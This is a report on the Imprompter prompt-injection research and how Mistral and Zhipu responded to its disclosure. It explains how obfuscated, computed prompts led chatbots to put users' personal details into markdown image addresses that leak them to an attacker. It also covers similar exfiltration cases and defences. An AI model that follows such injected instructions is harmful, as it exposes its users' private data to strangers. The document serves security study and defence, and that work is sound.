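# How Mistral and ChatGLM responded to the Imprompter vulnerability disclosure

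## What the researchers found and reported

Imprompter is an attack on AI chatbots in which a string of text that looks like gibberish makes a chatbot collect a user's personal details and send them to an attacker. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) developed the attack and demonstrated it on two commercial chatbots, Le Chat from the French company Mistral AI and ChatGLM from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). They told both companies about the flaw in September 2024 and published their paper in October.

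Six of the seven authors worked at the University of California San Diego: Xiaohan Fu, Shuheng Li, Zihan Wang, Rajesh K. Gupta, Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick and Earlence Fernandes. Yihao Liu was at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

Both chatbots are large language model (LLM) agents. An LLM on its own only produces text. An agent joins the model to software that acts on the text, for example by running code, opening a web page or showing a picture. This software scans the model's output as it arrives and carries out any command it recognises in the agreed format. The user normally sees the result but not the command.

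In a prompt injection attack, a model working for a user reads an attacker's text and follows it as an instruction. The user is the victim in Imprompter, whereas in jailbreaking the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. What an attacker can do to the user depends on which tools the agent has. Fu and colleagues mention that an attack could make unwanted hotel bookings or delete files, but they chose to target the ability to contact a web address because most of the agents they surveyed had it.

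### How the details leave the chat

In the paper's example, a job applicant named Alice wants help with a cover letter. She searches a site where people share ready-made prompts and finds one that is supposed to help. She cannot read it, but she pastes it into Le Chat along with her letter.

The model follows the concealed instruction. It extracts Alice's name, phone number, email address, city and postcode, and the post she is applying for. It writes these one after another into a web address on a server the attacker controls, and puts the address inside a markdown image. Markdown is a simple notation for formatting text, and a chat window displays a markdown image by loading the picture at its address.

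To show the picture, Alice's browser requests it from the attacker's server without her clicking on anything. The request includes the picture's full address, which contains her details, so the attacker receives them along with her IP address. The server returns a transparent one-pixel picture. Alice sees an empty reply, assumes that the prompt does not work and looks for another.

An empty reply is a little odd and might make a wary user wonder, but it doesn't mention the leak. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a 2026 paper on injection attacks against agents, counts attacks that leave no trace in the agent's final reply separately from those the agent openly reports, because an open report gives the user a chance to respond.

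The model writes the markup used in the leak but never contacts the attacker's server. The renderer, the part of the chat software that turns the model's text into what the user sees, treats the attacker's image like any other and causes the browser to request it.

The attack's success also depended on the renderer. Occasionally the chatbot wrote exactly the image command that the attacker wanted, but wrapped it in a code block. The attack then failed because a renderer displays a code block as literal text and does not fetch the address inside it. Meta's chatbot software removed any web address that the model generated, which left Fu and colleagues no suitable way to attack it, so they built their own agent on Meta's Llama 3.1 model instead.

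A vendor can therefore stop this leak without making the model better at resisting hostile prompts. Mistral did so by blocking external images. ChatGLM could leak data through images or through a browsing tool that could open an address directly. Using a related model, the researchers computed prompts that sent out words from a conversation through the browser command.

### Why the prompts are unreadable

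The image trick was already known. In *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, a blog post prompted by *Wired*'s report on the attack, Willison (2024) called Imprompter a new variant of the trick and identified the obfuscation as the novel part. Willison had also written about a case in December 2023 in which the company Writer dismissed a private report of the same kind of leak.

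Earlier injections of this sort were in plain English, so anyone who read one before pasting it could see that it instructed the chatbot to put parts of the conversation into a web address. An Imprompter prompt mixes fragments of several languages with punctuation and scraps of what looks like code. The researchers point out that a person can find hints of its purpose only in hindsight, after learning what it does.

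MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists other ways to hide instructions, including very small text, text in the same colour as the background, and encodings such as base64. Alice's prompt is in full view and she pastes it herself, so it needs none of these techniques.

The researchers computed the prompts on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, for Le Chat and GLM-4-9B, with 9 billion, for ChatGLM. Their algorithm started from a rough instruction and repeatedly swapped one token (a word or part of a word) for another, keeping the swaps that made the model more likely to write the desired command across a set of sample conversations. The finished prompts also worked on the commercial products, although the researchers did not know exactly which models those products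 used.

The prompt the researchers used to extract personal data on Le Chat took 16 hours to compute, starting from an edited version of a prompt from an earlier 44-hour run. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, was 7,489. Ordinary prose scores below 10 on the same model. A vendor could try to reject prompts with such high scores, but the researchers doubted this would be reliable because some harmless machine-tuned prompts also score high, and an attacker may be able to find low-scoring prompts that people still cannot read.

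### Tests on Le Chat and ChatGLM

The researchers tested two forms of the attack on the live products, running each prompt once per conversation. One form extracts keywords that reveal what a conversation is about. For this form, they used 100 general conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats between people and ChatGPT from late 2022 and early 2023. They report that up to about 70% of the words the attack extracted from the products came from the conversation.

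The other form extracts personal data, as in Alice's case. The researchers tested it on 25 conversations about job, visa and other applications from WildChat, a dataset of real chats. Where the dataset had redacted a personal detail, they put in a fake one. They then identified by hand the items that counted as personal data, an average of 7.4 per conversation.

The researchers scored the results on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items sent to the attacker that are personal data from the conversation. Recall is the share of the personal data in the conversation that reaches the attacker. Suppose a conversation contains a name, phone number, home address and passport number, and the chatbot sends the attacker the name, the phone number and the words "applying for a visa". Precision is 67%, because two of the three items sent are personal data, and recall is 50%, because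 two of the four personal details were sent.

As the example suggests, precision understates how well the prompts worked, because they asked for some context as well as personal data, and every useful piece of context counts as a mistake. Both measures exclude conversations in which the chatbot failed to produce a working command.

For comparison, the researchers tested a plain-English prompt with the same purpose. The table shows the results for personal data, using the paper's labels for the prompts.

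| Product | Prompt | Working image command | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat | Unreadable (T10) | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| Le Chat | Plain English (N6) | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM | Unreadable (T11) | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM | Unreadable (T12) | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM | Plain English (N6) | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

On Le Chat, the unreadable prompt produced a working image command in all 25 conversations. Recall was 41.2%, so an attacker would get about three of the roughly seven personal details in a typical conversation. A name, a phone number and an email address are enough to identify someone.

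The plain-English prompt was slightly more accurate when it worked, but it worked in only 11 of the 25. Multiplying each prompt's success rate by its accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of personal details leaked overall, about 41% for the unreadable prompt and 21% for the plain one. On Le Chat, the computation therefore made the attack more reliable and harder to recognise, but slightly less accurate.

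ChatGLM gave mixed results. Prompt T11 produced a working command in 24 of 25 conversations but leaked nothing useful, because the chatbot always put the same term from the prompt into the address. Prompt T12 reached 63.0% recall, the highest in the table, although only about a third of what it sent out was personal data. On the downloadable GLM-4-9B, the same prompt's recall was only 16.8%. The researchers suspected that the model behind ChatGLM was much larger than the one they had used for the computation. If so, their local tests did not reliably predict how a prompt would perform on the product, and could overestimate or underestimate it.

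The paper's abstract gives the attack on Le Chat "a nearly 80% success rate", and its introduction gives 80% as the precision, but the paper's own table lists a precision of 70.4% for Le Chat. The higher figure is much closer to the 79.8% that the same prompt scored on Mistral Nemo on the researchers' own machines. "Success rate" is also a loose name for precision. It could be read as how often the chatbot sent a request to the attacker's server, which was 100% for Le Chat. The share of a user's personal data that got out was 41.2%.

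These percentages all come from a test of only 25 conversations. Each conversation counts for four percentage points in the command column, so the gap between 96% and 92% is a single conversation. A chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently each time, and one run per conversation does not show how much the results would vary.

The test conversations came from datasets, and no real user lost any data. The researchers did not measure how many people would paste an unreadable prompt into a chatbot. They suggested that an attacker could instead put the prompt on a web page or in an email and wait for the user to ask the agent for a summary, but they did not test either route. The web route is realistic, since Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has found prompt injections on live malicious websites, some of them aimed at leaking sensitive information.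 That finding does not show whether Imprompter's prompts would still work in the middle of a long web page. The tests also used the models and products of 2024, so the results cannot show how either company's current chatbot would respond.

### The reports to the companies

The researchers reported the flaw privately to both vendors and allowed time for a fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. They contacted Mistral on September 9, 2024, and Mistral had a fix in place by September 13. They first contacted the ChatGLM team on September 18, but it answered only after several attempts to reach it. Shortly before the researchers finished the paper, the team told them it was starting work on the problem.

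## Mistral's response: blocking external images in Le Chat

Mistral's team replied promptly to the September 9, 2024 report, acknowledged the vulnerability and rated it medium severity. By September 13 it had stopped Le Chat from displaying markdown images from external addresses, and Fu and colleagues confirmed that the fix worked. Le Chat's users were therefore protected about five weeks before the working prompts appeared in the paper, which is dated October 19.

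Mistral responded quickly, in four days, but the weakness was not new. The paper cites a 2023 article by Roman Samoilenko about using markdown images to steal chat data from ChatGPT, and Mistral didn't launch Le Chat until February 2024. Mistral could have blocked external images from the start, even without knowing about unreadable prompts.

Mistral did not publish its reasons for the medium rating, but the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method that rates flaws from 0 to 10, gives a similar result. In version 3.1, a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over the internet to read confidential data, but not to change or delete anything, has a base score of 6.5 (medium) if the victim has to take some action. Alice, the job applicant in the paper's example, had to paste the prompt. If the victim did not have to do anything, the score would be 7.5 (high).

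### What the fix changes for Alice

Suppose Alice pastes the same prompt and cover letter into Le Chat the day after the fix. The model may still follow the attacker's instructions, up to and including writing the image command with her details in it.

According to Fu and colleagues, the renderer now shows an image placeholder in the conversation window. Alice's browser does not request the picture, so the attacker receives neither her details nor her IP address. Her details remain in the conversation, where she put them. She may wonder why a cover-letter prompt produced a picture, but she cannot learn from the placeholder that someone tried to steal her data.

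Because the renderer blocks every external image, the fix stops any prompt that tries to send data out through one, including the plain-English prompt, the unreadable one, and any computed later. The fix also doesn't depend on which model is running, and Mistral released two new ones, Pixtral and an updated Mistral Small, on September 17, four days after the fix. If Mistral had instead trained one model to refuse the researchers' prompts, it would have had to check each later model again, and attackers could have computed new prompts against any with open weights.

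The model can still follow an attacker's instructions, so data can leak wherever there is another way to send it out. An attacker could have the model write an ordinary link with Alice's details in its address, which would leak them if she clicked on it. If the model had a tool that opens web pages or sends emails, the attack might not need a click. Blocking images also doesn't stop attacks that misuse a tool without leaking data, for example by deleting a user's files.

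The drawback is that users can no longer see pictures from other websites inside the chat. If a user asks for a photograph of a bird and the model returns the address of one on a public site, the chat shows a placeholder.

Willison approved of the tradeoff, writing that Mistral had locked down markdown images "as all chat interfaces should". Fu and colleagues were more wary of restrictions in general, writing that limiting an agent's tools can protect against their attacks but makes the agent less useful, and so may be a poor choice in the longer term. Their example was Meta's chatbot, which could use only a few tools. Mistral's restriction was much narrower. In November 2024 the company added image generation to Le Chat, which is compatible with the block if the images come from Mistral's own servers.

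### How Mistral described the flaw

On the day the fix was ready, Mistral announced it in its *Changelog* (2026), a public list of product changes aimed mainly at developers. The entry credits Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes, two of the paper's seven authors, with reporting an "obfuscated prompt method that could lead to data exfiltration". Exfiltration means sending private data out without the user's knowledge.

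The entry refers only to "a mitigation" and does not mention images. The disclosure note at the end of the researchers' paper is the source for the date of the report, the severity rating and the feature that Mistral switched off.

In its entry, Mistral also says that the attack required users to "willingfully copy and paste adversarial prompts" and to give the model personal data, and that "No user was impacted and no data was exfiltrated." The researchers did not make either statement.

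The statement about pasting matches the researchers' demonstrations. Alice pasted the prompt willingly, but she thought it would improve her cover letter. A user also does not have to supply personal data with the prompt. In another demonstration by Fu and colleagues, a man gives Le Chat his résumé and asks which jobs would suit him. The prompt comes later in the same conversation, which already contains his details for the model to collect.

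Fu and colleagues also considered delivering the prompt through web pages and email, which works only if the agent can read them. Mistral lists web search as a new Le Chat feature on November 18, 2024, two months after the fix. Pasting was therefore probably the main way for a hostile prompt to get into Le Chat in September, and Mistral's description was reasonable at the time. It no longer described the risk well once Le Chat could read text from elsewhere.

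No public evidence supports or contradicts Mistral's statement that no user was affected, and the company did not explain how it had checked. The browser's request to the attacker's server would not have passed through Mistral's systems, but the company could have searched stored conversations for image addresses containing personal details. The statement must refer only to real users' data, because the researchers had sent test conversations from the live product to their own server.

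Cluley (2024), in *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data*, wrote more cautiously that there was no evidence that malicious attackers had used the technique to steal personal information. This claim is easier to defend than Mistral's, since a victim who saw only an empty reply would have had little reason to report a theft.

### A later leak through email

By 2025 Le Chat could work with a user's email, and a researcher using the name neuroXploit found a way to exploit this. 0DIN, a network that Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward people who find flaws in AI models, published a summary titled *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*.

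The attacker sends the victim an email containing hostile instructions, so the victim does not have to paste a prompt. When Le Chat handles the email, it follows the instructions and sends data from the conversation to a web address the attacker controls, along with the victim's IP address and information about their browser. It first encodes the data in base64, as a string of letters and digits, so a name or phone number is not obvious in the web address. The attack is very close to the email route that Fu and colleagues had described but not tested.

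The IP address and browser information suggest that the request came from the victim's own browser, as it did in Alice's case. 0DIN reserves the full report for paying customers, and the public summary does not identify what triggered the request. If an image triggered it, Mistral's block had a gap or was no longer in place.

0DIN lists the flaw as disclosed on August 27, 2025, and published on March 5, 2026. It rates the severity as low and the social impact as "minimal", a category for flaws whose effects stay with individual users. The severity rating is lower than the one Mistral gave Imprompter, even though this attack requires less action from the victim. The social-impact rating measures harm to society, so it is little help in judging how bad the leak would be for the person whose conversation was exposed.

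0DIN's summary includes no reply from Mistral, and Mistral's changelog has no entry about the email flaw. Mistral may have fixed the flaw without announcing it, so its public record does not show whether it responded to this report as quickly as it did to the one in 2024.

Mistral gives users general advice about prompt injection. Its chatbot can now use connectors, which link it to outside services through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Mistral's *MCP Connectors* distinguishes functions that read information from those that take actions, such as sending an email or changing a record. Mistral considers the second kind riskier and advises users to approve each use by hand until they are confident in how the connector behaves. It mentions built-in protections against injected instructions but also tells users to check a tool's inputs and outputs for anything unexpected.

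Mistral's *Using my MCP connectors with le Chat* advises choosing "Allow always" only for servers and tools that the user fully trusts to run unsupervised. Mistral's *Security* warns that files, web pages and comments the company's coding agent reads can contain attempts to redirect the agent's behaviour.

This approach requires much more from the user than the image block did. The block could protect Alice without her knowing about it. With an email connector, she would have to read an approval request and notice that the message contained her phone number or was going to a stranger. She would at least have a chance to stop the leak, which she never had with the invisible image. But Mistral also suggests approving frequently used reading functions in advance to reduce the number of requests. A hostile email could then reach the model without any approval, and if the data left through a link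 or an image, Alice would not see a request to approve sending an email either.

### How Mistral has recorded other security reports

Mistral's changelog runs from January 2024 to October 2026 and has only two entries with a security label. One is about Imprompter. In the other, from August 27, 2025, Mistral credits unnamed Microsoft researchers with reporting a different kind of leak.

A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the network may still see the size of each piece. They can use these sizes to estimate token lengths, which can reveal something about the conversation. Mistral added an extra field to each piece to prevent this.

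Here Mistral explained exactly what it had changed and warned that the new field might break some applications. Developers needed these details because they might have to update their software. The 2024 fix needed no action from anyone, which may be why Mistral put so little detail in that entry.

Mistral has since published a more formal notice for customers who run its software on their own computers. In an advisory dated March 16, 2026, Mistral (2026) describes a flaw in software, including versions of Le Chat, that could let a malicious user access files without permission. The advisory includes a reference number, a CVSS score of 7.0 (high) and a list of the versions that need an update, but it does not name who reported the flaw. If Mistral had recorded Imprompter in this form, readers could have seen how the company arrived at "medium".

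### Whether the block is still in place

Le Chat is now called Vibe. Mistral launched Vibe in May 2026, combining the chatbot with tools for longer tasks and for coding. According to Mistral's *Le Chat is now Vibe*, users keep their login and old conversations, and the web address is still chat.mistral.ai. On September 22, Mistral merged Vibe's separate modes for quick chats and longer tasks and kept the same address.

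It is unclear whether Vibe still blocks external images. Mistral has not announced in its changelog that it lifted the block, but it did not mention the block in the 2024 entry either, so it could easily have lifted it without an announcement. Mistral has also rebuilt much of the product since then, and the old chat window's restriction may not have carried over.

The security company Adversa AI treats the leak as still open. Its undated rating of the product, *Mistral Le Chat Agent Security Risks*, lists image rendering among the ways data can get out. The company found no documented filter on Le Chat's output and recommends turning off images from external addresses, which Mistral did in September 2024. The rating cites the Imprompter paper as its evidence on images but does not mention the fix that the paper reports. Adversa AI does not describe a new test, so its rating is weak evidence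 that the block is no longer in place.

Someone with a web server could test whether Vibe loads external images by asking it to display a harmless picture from that server, then checking the server's log for a request. A request from the user's browser would mean that external images were loading again. If no request arrived, the tester would still need to confirm that the model had written a working image command, since it might have declined or put the command in a code block.

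## ChatGLM's response: a late reply and no confirmed fix

ChatGLM is the name of both a chatbot at chatglm.cn and a family of language models. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, builds both. The models have close ties to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where a research group led by Jie Tang published code for them on GitHub under the account THUDM.

Fu and colleagues first contacted the ChatGLM team on September 18, 2024, nine days after they wrote to Mistral. They made several attempts through various channels, including a public post, number 592, in THUDM's GitHub repository for the GLM-4 models. The team replied a month later, on October 18, that it had begun working on the problem. In their last public update, the researchers reported that ChatGLM had not addressed the flaw as of October 21.

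The reply came one day after *Wired* reported on the attack. Neither the company nor the researchers have said what prompted it.

The team said on Friday, October 18, that it had started, and the last update came on Monday, October 21. With only a weekend between them, that update is poor evidence that the team failed to follow through. The month of silence is better evidence of slow handling, although it included China's week-long National Day holiday. The researchers also did not list all the channels they tried, so some of their messages may never have reached anyone responsible for the chatbot.

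The delay mattered because the researchers published while ChatGLM was still vulnerable. Their project page included a ChatGLM prompt, attached to Alice's cover letter and ready to copy, and they wrote that readers should still be able to reproduce the leak. The prompt sent the details to the researchers' server, so an attacker would have had to change the address and perhaps recompute the prompt, but could start from a working example.

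### The GitHub post

The researchers probably posted issue 592, a public report in the THUDM/GLM-4 repository on GitHub, between October 15 and 19, about four weeks after their first report. GitHub numbers issues in order, and Ecosyste.ms' *THUDM/GLM-4 issues and pull requests*, an index of the repository, dates number 589 to about October 15. The researchers cited number 592 in a paper dated October 19. The post looks like a late attempt to get attention after private messages had failed.

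The repository was an odd place to report a fault in the chatbot, because it holds code for running and adapting the downloadable models. Most of the issues from that autumn are about error messages, memory use and further training. In issue 589, a user asks which model chatglm.cn uses.

By mid-November, issue 592 was no longer on THUDM's list of open issues, which suggests that someone had closed or removed it. That is very weak evidence of a fix. The index, which stops in mid-October, marks more than 30 issues as open, and only one of them was still on THUDM's list a month later. Issue 592 may have been removed in a general clear-out, whether or not anyone had dealt with it.

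Searches in English, and a more limited one in Chinese, found neither the text of the issue nor any announcement of a fix. The repository's front page, now titled *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), lists no project updates between June 2024 and April 2025, and the updates on either side of that gap are about new models and a technical report. A company might not announce a change to its chatbot there, so the gap doesn't show that Zhipu did nothing. Zhipu may have fixed the flaw without telling anyone, as companies often do with changes that need no action from users.

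### What a fix would have to cover

Mistral closed the leak in Le Chat by blocking external images. The same change would have stopped the prompts the researchers tested on the live ChatGLM product, which all used images, but it would not have blocked the other route they identified, through ChatGLM's browsing tool.

The researchers computed two prompts for the browsing route against GLM-4-9B and ran them on their own machines. One prompt produced a working browser command 92.4% of the time and the other 87.0%. The researchers did not report testing this route on the live product, so it is unclear how well it would have worked there.

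Zhipu could have made it harder to leak data through the browsing tool by letting the tool open only addresses the user had typed or a search had returned. The tool would then not open an address the model had built from Alice's phone number. This restriction would make the tool somewhat less useful, since a browsing agent sometimes has good reason to build an address itself, for example to fill in a search form.

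The company also promoted browsing as a feature. In the technical report on its models, Team GLM (2024) described a version of GLM-4 that decides when to browse the web, run Python code or generate an image, and rated it equal to or better than OpenAI's equivalent at finding information online. Turning browsing off altogether would have removed much of what made the product an agent.

A complete fix was therefore probably harder for Zhipu than for Mistral. That doesn't explain the month without a reply, and Zhipu could have blocked images first and worked on the browser afterwards.

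### The open-source argument

The company told *Wired* that its model was secure and that it released models openly so the open-source community could scrutinise them. Its statement did not address the flaw.

The argument has some merit. Fu and colleagues chose their targets partly because each product had a related model they could download and work on. If Zhipu had never released a model, they might not have examined ChatGLM, and someone less scrupulous might have found the leak first. They also reported the leak privately before publishing. Zhipu had asked for this scrutiny, but it took a month to reply to the researchers.

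Open weights also helped the researchers build the attack. Their algorithm needs the model's weights to calculate gradients, which estimate how swapping one token for another would change the model's output. Fu and colleagues thought their prompts might not transfer to a product with no similar open model, and wrote that computing prompts directly against a closed model would probably be extremely challenging. The better of the two ChatGLM prompts for personal data took 19 hours to compute, starting from an earlier failed attempt. GLM-4-9B is small enough for this kind of computation to fit on a single professional graphics card.

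ChatGLM would still have leaked personal details if its weights had been private, because the plain-English prompt needed no computation and worked in 10 of 25 conversations. By the same rough estimate as for Le Chat, the plain prompt leaked about 19% of the personal details overall, and the better of the unreadable prompts leaked about 58%. On this small sample, access to the weights roughly tripled the share of details leaked and made the prompt much harder to recognise.

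Outsiders also probably could not inspect the model that ChatGLM's users were talking to. In the slides *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, Tang (2024) describes the small ChatGLM-6B as open source, but GLM-4 as "not open-sourced, but available through API", so developers could send it requests but not download it. The company later released GLM-4-9B, the model the researchers used, but the researchers suspected that the chatbot ran a much larger one.

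If they were right, outsiders who could not study the model in the product could still download one similar enough to compute attacks that worked on it.

The biggest weakness in the company's argument is that the data leaked through the renderer, which is separate from the model. Studying every parameter of GLM-4-9B would not reveal whether ChatGLM's chat window would load an image from an outside server.

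The open-source community could not repair the renderer either, because it was part of Zhipu's own product. The researchers could not write a fix and send it to the maintainers, as people often can with open-source software, so they could only describe the problem to Zhipu and wait.

### Security reports since then

On October 24, 2024, three days after the researchers' last update, a separate flaw became public in another Zhipu product, the coding assistant CodeGeeX. PT Security's *PT-2024-33001* (2024) credits the discovery to Sourajeet Majumder, who was not one of the Imprompter authors.

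The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-48141 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-48141* (2024), a copy of the catalogue record with added data, an attacker could use a crafted message in the chat box of CodeGeeX version 2.17.0 to steal all earlier and later messages between the user and the assistant. The description does not explain how the crafted message would reach the victim or how the stolen data would reach the attacker, so it is impossible to tell how closely the method resembled Imprompter's.

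The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the flaw a severity score of 7.5 (high) and noted that a working demonstration existed. Mistral rated Imprompter as medium severity, but the difference may be due only to CISA's assumption that the victim does not have to do anything.

The record links to Majumder's write-up and the CodeGeeX install page, but not to any notice from Zhipu. PT Security suggested turning off the chat box until a patch was available. An April 2026 copy of OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-48141* (2024) still listed no vendor solution. These catalogues depend on someone sending them an update, and Zhipu has released many products since, so the flaw may be long gone. As with ChatGLM, no public notice confirms this.

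Another company besides Zhipu had this problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-48139* (2024), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the coding assistant Blackbox AI in the same words and has the same score and publication date.

By 2026 Z.ai was reporting security flaws to others. On August 14 it opened a disclosure site for flaws that its GLM models had found. According to Axios (2026), Z.ai counted more than 2,400 and considered over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

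On this site, Z.ai reports flaws to other organisations and relies on them to respond, as Fu and colleagues did in 2024. The site is not a response to Imprompter, and a list of flaws in other people's software does not show how quickly Z.ai handles a report about its own chatbot.

The same announcement does bear on the argument the company had made to *Wired*. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public. Z.ai worried that people would use the model to attack other software, whereas Imprompter used a model to compute attacks on a related chatbot. In both cases, though, open release helps attackers as well as defenders, and Z.ai acknowledged this drawback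 in 2026.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 against agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. When testers kept adapting their attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them for longer than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but not as long as the closed American ones.

A model like this might write the attacker's image command less often than the 2024 one did. But prompts already in circulation are an easier test than prompts computed against GLM-5.2's own weights, which Imprompter would use. CAISI's results also cover only the model, not the chatbot's renderer, so they don't show whether ChatGLM would still load the image if the model wrote the command.

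## Wired's report and the argument over removing a feature

Matt Burgess reported on Imprompter in *Wired* on October 17, 2024, two days before the date on the researchers' paper. He spoke to two of the researchers and an outside expert, and both vendors gave him statements.

The article printed both the unreadable prompt and its plain-English version. "We hide the goal of the attack in plain sight," Xiaohan Fu told Burgess, in a remark Cluley also quotes.

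Fu also suggested that such prompts work because models may learn hidden relationships between tokens that go beyond natural language, almost as if there were "a different language that the model understands". Marcus quotes this passage from the article in *When it comes to security, LLMs are like Swiss cheese*.

Some of this language is ordinary translation. One prompt computed for GLM-4 contains the Chinese word for "above" where the researchers' starting text had the English word. Willison explained the prompts as a mix of tokens from several languages that have the same effect as the original English. But translation does not explain "COVID" and "Bauer", which both appear in Alice's prompt.

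GW Engineering's *Prompts to Large Language Models Have Evil Twins* (2025) describes the same effect in a study by other researchers, where jumbled strings could often replace readable prompts and produce the same behaviour. This makes Fu's idea more plausible, but the idea is still a hypothesis, and the Imprompter paper does not test it.

Earlence Fernandes compared the attack to malware. The comparison partly fits because Alice's prompt makes the chatbot carry out several steps she never asked for, from picking out her details to building a working web address. Unlike most malware, the prompt installs nothing on her computer and can use only the tools the chatbot already has. Fu and colleagues instead compare the way harmful prompts and malware spread. People now share prompts online much as they share apps, so the researchers expect that people will sometimes share harmful ones by mistake.

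Dan McInerney, the lead threat researcher at the security company Protect AI, thought the work improved automated attacks but did not uncover a new weakness. The researchers' tests support him, since a plain-English prompt also leaked data from both chatbots, though less reliably. He nevertheless called releasing an agent that accepts arbitrary user input "a high-risk activity", as Gülen (2024) reports in *Your AI chatbot could be leaking your secrets*. He expected more opportunities for attack as people gave agents more authority to act for them, according to 9to5Mac's *PSA*.

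The *Wired* article contains a few small errors. It counts eight researchers, but the paper names seven. It also repeats the paper's headline figure of nearly 80%, which is too high for Le Chat itself.

In the leak, the browser requests an image from the attacker's address, and the attacker's server returns a transparent pixel. Burgess wrote that the LLM visits the address and responds with the pixel. The first part of this mistake is easy to make because "the LLM agent" visits the address in the paper's example, and an agent includes the software around the model.

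### Was Mistral's fix one of the first?

Fernandes told Burgess that this was likely one of the first times an adversarial prompt example had led to a product fix. He was wrong if "adversarial prompt" includes handwritten prompts, because several companies had already dealt with the same leak through images.

Roman Samoilenko published his article about the leak in ChatGPT in April 2023. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the leak to OpenAI the same month. He also told Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same problem. Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading images in general in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Mistral made much the same change 16 months later.

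Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* includes the test file that Rehberger used on Claude, a short biography of Albert Einstein with a plain-English instruction in the middle. The instruction told Claude to introduce itself as Mallory and to load an image whose address contained a 20-word summary of the user's earlier messages. Rehberger reported the flaw on July 12, 2023, and Anthropic closed the report on July 26. After the fix, Claude no longer loaded such images automatically, and users had to click "Show Image" to see one.

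OpenAI took much longer. In early 2023 it had no programme for rewarding people who reported flaws, and Rehberger found little interest there in fixing this one. The company first declined to fix it, then introduced a partial fix in December 2023, about eight months after his report.

This kind of flaw was already familiar when Mistral fixed Le Chat. Willison's list of products in which researchers had found ways to steal data through prompt injection has ten entries before Le Chat, including Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack.

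Fernandes may have meant only prompts that an algorithm computes, which is how he and his co-authors use the term "adversarial examples". On that reading his claim is plausible, because none of the fixes at Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI began with such a prompt. But Le Chat would have needed the same repair if the researchers had sent Mistral only their plain-English prompt.

### The case for and against blocking images

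Fernandes and Willison agreed that Mistral's fix worked but disagreed about whether it was a good approach. Fernandes repeated to Burgess the paper's warning that limiting an agent's tools may be a poor choice in the long term, while Willison wanted the same block in every chat interface.

Willison's view follows from what he calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection of such cases, he argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. He does not think making the model better at refusing is enough. In his words, "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

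When Alice used Le Chat, it could read her cover letter, accept a prompt written by a stranger, and load an image from the stranger's server. Mistral could hardly remove the first two abilities without making the chatbot useless for her purpose, but she didn't need images from other websites to get help with a cover letter.

The researchers' objection is stronger for tools that send email or open web pages. These tools can also leak data, but an assistant is much less useful without them. So although Willison is right about images in a chat window, the researchers are right that vendors cannot deal with every leak by removing the tool involved.

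Blocking images is also harder than it sounds if a vendor wants to make exceptions. Many products use a Content Security Policy, a list that a website sends to the browser of the places from which it may load images and other material. A mistake in the list can reopen the leak, as two cases in Willison's collection show:

- Salesforce's list for its AgentForce product included a domain that had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it themselves and received customer data there.
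- The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. An attacker could put the contents of a user's emails into the address of a form, and the form saved them when the browser tried to load the "image".

The block also has to cover every place where the product's output appears. Willison noted in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain external images, so data leaked when the user opened a message.

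A vendor that blocks all external images, as Mistral did, has no list to maintain, but it still has to apply the block in each of its apps.

### Filtering out strange prompts

A vendor could instead leave every tool in place and reject prompts that look like gibberish. Fu and colleagues doubted this would be reliable because harmless prompts can also look odd.

A perplexity filter could also miss attacks written in plain English. In the researchers' results, all 12 unreadable text prompts have a perplexity above 1,900, while the plain-English prompts they wrote for comparison score between 110 and 616. A filter that rejected anything above 1,000 would have stopped every unreadable prompt and let through every plain one. Lowering the limit to 100 would catch those too, but the vendor would risk rejecting ordinary requests that contain code or web addresses.

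A filter for text would also miss instructions in pictures. The researchers slightly altered six images so that PaliGemma, a small open-weight image-reading model from Google, would write the attacker's command. The model produced a working command in 82.0% to 87.8% of tests. The changes were particularly hard to notice in a picture of doughnuts, among the dots of the frosting. The researchers ran these tests only on their own machines because they found no suitable commercial product.

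### Checking each address

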